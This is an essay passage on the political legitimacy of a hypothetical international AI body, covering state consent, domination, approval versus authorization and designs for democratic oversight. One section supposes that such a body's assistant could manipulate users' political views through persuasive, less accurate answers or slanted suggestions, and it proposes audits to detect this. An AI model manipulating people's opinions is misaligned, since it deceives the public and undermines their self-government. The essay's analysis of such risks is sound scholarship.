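Many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. When such a government signs a treaty, its consent cannot make the treaty legitimate. Weak democracies often have little choice but to sign. A small country that stayed out of the World Trade Organization would suffer badly, so its signature is hardly voluntary. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, quote Joseph Weiler, who compares such consent to the consent people give when they upgrade their computer's operating system. Even a strong democracy's consent weakens as voters choose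 a parliament, the parliament supports a government, the government appoints a delegate and the delegate instructs officials abroad.

Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto over institutions that protect people. A democracy's refusal is not always decisive either. Buchanan and Keohane give the examples of a majority that persecutes a minority, and a democracy that wages an unjust war and objects to the institution set up to restrain it.

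Buchanan and Keohane hold that there is a strong presumption against an institution that lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, although not every such democracy has to agree. A minister who closes clinics over cost or privacy is doing something far less serious than persecuting a minority. On their view, the AI body could remain legitimate in the countries that still wanted it, but it would have a poor case for ruling in the one that did not.

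Their other standards are that an institution should provide benefits people could not otherwise get, avoid serious injustice, and keep to its own procedures. An AI body with unique treatments would do very well at providing such benefits. But if its treaty lets members leave and it refuses to go when one does, it violates its own procedures, however many people it cures. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. So the AI body is not obliged to stay merely because it alone can supply a drug.

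The case for acting without consent is strongest in dictatorships, because the usual appeal to a people's right to govern itself is unconvincing when the people do not govern. But the AI body does not gain authority just because a dictator lacks it. It would still need some reason, beyond unreliable polls, to think that people in the country wanted it there. It would also have to consider what the police might do to patients who accepted its help.

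### When one country can block everybody

Requiring consent seems to do the most harm when a problem needs every country's cooperation. If each of 195 governments had a 99 percent chance of agreeing to a plan, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be only about 14 percent. A single holdout can spoil a global public good, which is a benefit nobody can be shut out of, such as a stable climate.

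Many international lawyers expected such problems to push the law away from consent. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) looked for that change in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law had kept much of its basis in consent, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal arrangements and unilateral action, in which consent mattered less and some states often stood clearly above others. The Financial Action Task Force, for instance, has about 40 members. It sets standards against terrorist financing and publishes lists of countries that fall short, including non-members.

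Krisch's findings weaken the idea that the public gains power when governments' consent matters less. Powerful governments are more likely to gain it. Forethought's plan for an AI project in which the United States holds a majority of the votes would fit that pattern well.

The hold-out argument is also stronger for some of an AI body's work than for the rest. A country that allowed reckless AI development could endanger everyone, so other countries have a strong reason to deny it a veto over safety rules. A country that refuses a cancer treatment mostly harms its own patients. Such treatments are the benefit most likely to make the body popular, but they give it a weaker reason to override a government than safety does.

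### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit describes a problem that good results cannot solve. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave must keep the master's favor. Pettit calls this domination, and the remedy is a check that the weaker party can use, rather than a kinder master.

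An AI body that supplied a country's medicines and answered its citizens' questions every day would hold this kind of power, however well it behaved. A journalist whose child depended on one of its drugs might hesitate to investigate it. A government's right to leave is a crude check on that power, but it may be the only one most citizens have.

The body's defenders can reply that governments dominate people too, and that a patient can stop taking a pill more easily than a citizen can change countries. But a patient with no other source of the drug is not really free to stop taking it. Defenders can also offer independent courts, published records and an appeals process. Pettit's theory allows for these safeguards, but only if the body could not abolish them when they became inconvenient.

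Some critics of Raz also think that judging authority by its results leaves out what is special about democracy. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, holds that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain why they bind people. A software company might draw up a better bus timetable than a town council, but it has no right to impose it. The principle of self-determination in international law rests on a similar idea, that people may prefer their own bad rulers to more competent foreigners.

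Samantha Besson, a Swiss international lawyer, defends consent for a different reason. In *Law Beyond the State*, a reply to Liam Murphy, she agrees that consent is not what makes international law legitimate but says it may have other justifications. In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), she finds one in reasonable disagreement among democratic states. One democracy may allow research on human embryos and another may ban it, after equally careful debates. If neither is plainly wrong, consent lets each keep its own answer. This argument supports the minister who closes the clinics over patient data, but it does little for a dictator, and it weakens when one country's choice endangers others.

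### Approval is not authorization

Even if 75 percent of people in the country tell a pollster they trust the AI body, they have not authorized it to act. The pollster chose the question, perhaps a thousand people answered it, and none of them had to consider the consequences. They did not say which powers the body should have or for how long, and they cannot take their answers back if it disappoints them.

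Using a service is no better as a form of permission. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives the example of social media, which gave people far more ways to speak and be heard, but left many of them asking why a few companies should set the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make those decisions fairer but cannot justify Meta's authority to make them. Abiri is writing about whether the public accepts AI systems' power, not whether that power is morally right, but in both cases being useful is different from having permission.

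The director can reasonably answer that elections are blunt too. A government that won 40 percent of the vote by promising to cut taxes did not ask voters about the clinics, and a careful poll may be better evidence of what people want on that subject. But an election also gives power to particular people under rules that the losers accepted beforehand, and it lets voters take that power away on a known date. Between elections, a government can legitimately do unpopular things, and the AI body would want the same freedom when it first had to ration a drug.

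Someone also has to judge whether an organization's results are good. In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015) argues that output legitimacy, though commonly equated with effectiveness, depends on whether results serve the public interest. Steffek thinks this requires protecting human rights, restraining powerful factions and making well-informed decisions, and that some protection from political pressure may help. The danger is technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on the interests they assume citizens have without considering the interests citizens express. Steffek therefore wants arrangements that allow a broad debate about the global public interest when one is needed.

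An AI body would need that debate early, because its patients' gratitude would not settle whether the next billion dollars should go to malaria or to a rare childhood disease. *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy* (Spitz, 2023) examines the argument, associated with Giandomenico Majone, that unelected experts can handle technical questions while politicians decide who gets what. Majone's best point is that an independent body can keep promises a government might break, such as holding to strict pollution rules during a recession. Spitz concludes that the case for unelected bodies depends on assumptions that are hard to maintain once spelled out. In medicine, the line between technical and political choices would be especially hard to draw, because designing one drug first makes patients who need another wait.

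### Which public?

Suppose the AI body serves two countries. The larger has 90 million people, 70 percent of whom support it. The smaller has 10 million, 40 percent of whom do. The body then has the support of 67 percent of the combined population, but most people in the smaller country do not support it. The director can truthfully claim majority support across the two countries, while a minister in the smaller country who wants the body out can truthfully say that it lacks majority support there.

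Adding the two countries together assumes that they form one public. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the world has no single public, because people do not regularly debate common problems across borders or agree on which problems a global majority should decide. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that some groups would probably lose every vote and that people's stakes are uneven. A country that hosts the body's data centres has more at stake in an accident than one that only buys its medicines.

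A national majority's authority can also be questioned. Four million people in the smaller country want the body to stay, and some may die without it. They could fairly ask why a border drawn by a nineteenth-century treaty should let six million fellow citizens decide for them. The best reply is that the same border determines who pays for their hospitals and which courts protect them. The country's own public therefore has the strongest claim to decide about clinics, provided that its institutions let people speak and protect those who are outvoted. People in other countries also deserve a say over an AI system that could cause harm abroad.

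### Support that the AI body produces

An international organization may have produced its public support itself. The British philosopher Bernard Williams addressed the general problem in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under his "critical theory principle", people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. For example, a regime that teaches every child that only the ruling family can keep order cannot cite their agreement as adults to justify its rule.

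It is hard to decide what counts as support that an organization has "produced". A cured patient's gratitude also comes from something the organization did, and nobody would call it manufactured. Williams suggested asking whether people would keep the belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. The patient would, but someone who found out that a homework assistant had been steering every conversation about politics might not. Williams was thinking of coercive power, which a chatbot lacks, but the worry also applies to an organization that uses the support to justify ruling.

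Two large studies from 2025 measured how well AI systems can persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and co-authors had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections.

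| Experiment | Participants in the study | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and co-authors, most persuasive version | 76,977 | 15.9 |
| Lin and co-authors, US: pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters | 2,306 | 3.9 |
| Lin and co-authors, US: pro-Trump chatbot, likely Harris voters | 2,306 | 1.5 |
| Lin and co-authors, Canada: voters on the other side | 1,530 | About 10 |
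| Lin and co-authors, Poland: voters on the other side | 2,118 | About 10 |

In the 2019 experiment on international organizations, the sentence about effectiveness raised confidence by the equivalent of 3.7 points on such a scale. One conversation with the most persuasive chatbot had about four times that effect, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. In Hackenburg's study, more than a third of the effect that the researchers rechecked remained a month later.

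Training and instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and instructions by up to 27 percent. The successful models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI body could therefore win support dishonestly without ordering anyone to lie, by rewarding its system for answers that left people more favourable.

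Both studies paid people to take part in a political conversation, which most voters would rather not do. Critics reasonably doubt that chatbots would move real elections by ten points. An AI body would get people's attention more easily, because they would already be asking its assistant about fevers and tax letters. It might also be able to change their opinions without arguing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and co-authors gave people slanted autocomplete suggestions while they wrote about public issues. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' own opinions moved towards the slant. Most participants did not notice, and warnings did not prevent the shift.

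A body that runs the most persuasive systems would have trouble using its own popularity as evidence, even if it had behaved perfectly, because outsiders could not tell that it had. It could let an independent auditor test the assistant's influence by randomly assigning some users to a version that sends every question about the body to an outside source. If support were 70 percent among ordinary users and 58 percent in this group, the assistant would probably account for the 12-point difference. The comparison would miss opinions that spread between the groups through friends and family, so the true effect could be larger.

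Auditors would also need to see how the body trained and instructed its system. Governments should be held to the same standard, since a government with its own chatbots or television channels can manufacture opposition just as easily.

### From approval to authorization

Public approval would count as authorization only if people knew which powers they were granting, decided under rules fixed in advance, and could change their decision later. Several existing proposals would meet at least some of these conditions.

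The most familiar option is an elected assembly. The international lawyer Thomas Franck proposed dividing the UN General Assembly into two chambers, one representing states and one directly elected by the people. An AI body could do the same and let the elected chamber block a budget or dismiss the director. But if seats were allocated by population, India would have about 250 times as many as Norway, and Norwegians might feel no more self-governing than the Danes in Weiler's example. Christiano doubts that such a system would work without worldwide parties and civic groups. He prefers a fair association of democratic states, with some limits on their right to refuse.

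Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, suggested a world legislature that would need four majorities to pass a law. The states in favor would have to represent most of the population of the UN's members, and the law would also need a majority in the General Assembly, in the Security Council and among the Council's five permanent members. No single country could block a law, though any three permanent members could. Governments would still cast the votes, so citizens of a dictatorship would gain no say.

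Citizens' panels avoid the need for worldwide parties. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss climate change, but governments had no duty to act on what they said. The EU's panels are also advisory. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia went further, promising to put the proposal of 160 randomly chosen citizens straight to a referendum. Almost 58 percent of voters backed the panel's new voting system, just short of the 60 percent required. An AI body could let a similar panel set its rules for sharing scarce medicines. The members would have to hear from critics, and they should not use the body's own assistant to prepare.

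Referendums fit the dispute over the clinics best. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue for a strong presumption that the people should debate and decide for themselves when accepting international law would significantly change a democracy's constitution or reduce its self-government. Switzerland joined the UN in 2002 only after 54.6 percent of voters and a bare majority of cantons had agreed. A country joining the AI body could hold such a vote and pass a law barring any government from leaving without another. The minister could then campaign to close the clinics but could not close them alone. The first vote would not bind people forever, and the body would have to keep its systems out of any later campaign.

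Many people like the idea of having a direct say at world level. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, ran a conjoint experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. People generally preferred a UN that kept or increased its authority and gave citizens representatives of their own. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. When the question described a world government as democratic and limited to global problems, majorities supported it in nearly every country, but not in the United States.

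These polls don't authorize an elected world assembly any more than other polls authorize an AI body. An assembly would need electoral districts, elections and national laws that make the results binding, and only governments can provide these at present. The European Parliament became directly elected in 1979 because the member governments had agreed to it in 1976.
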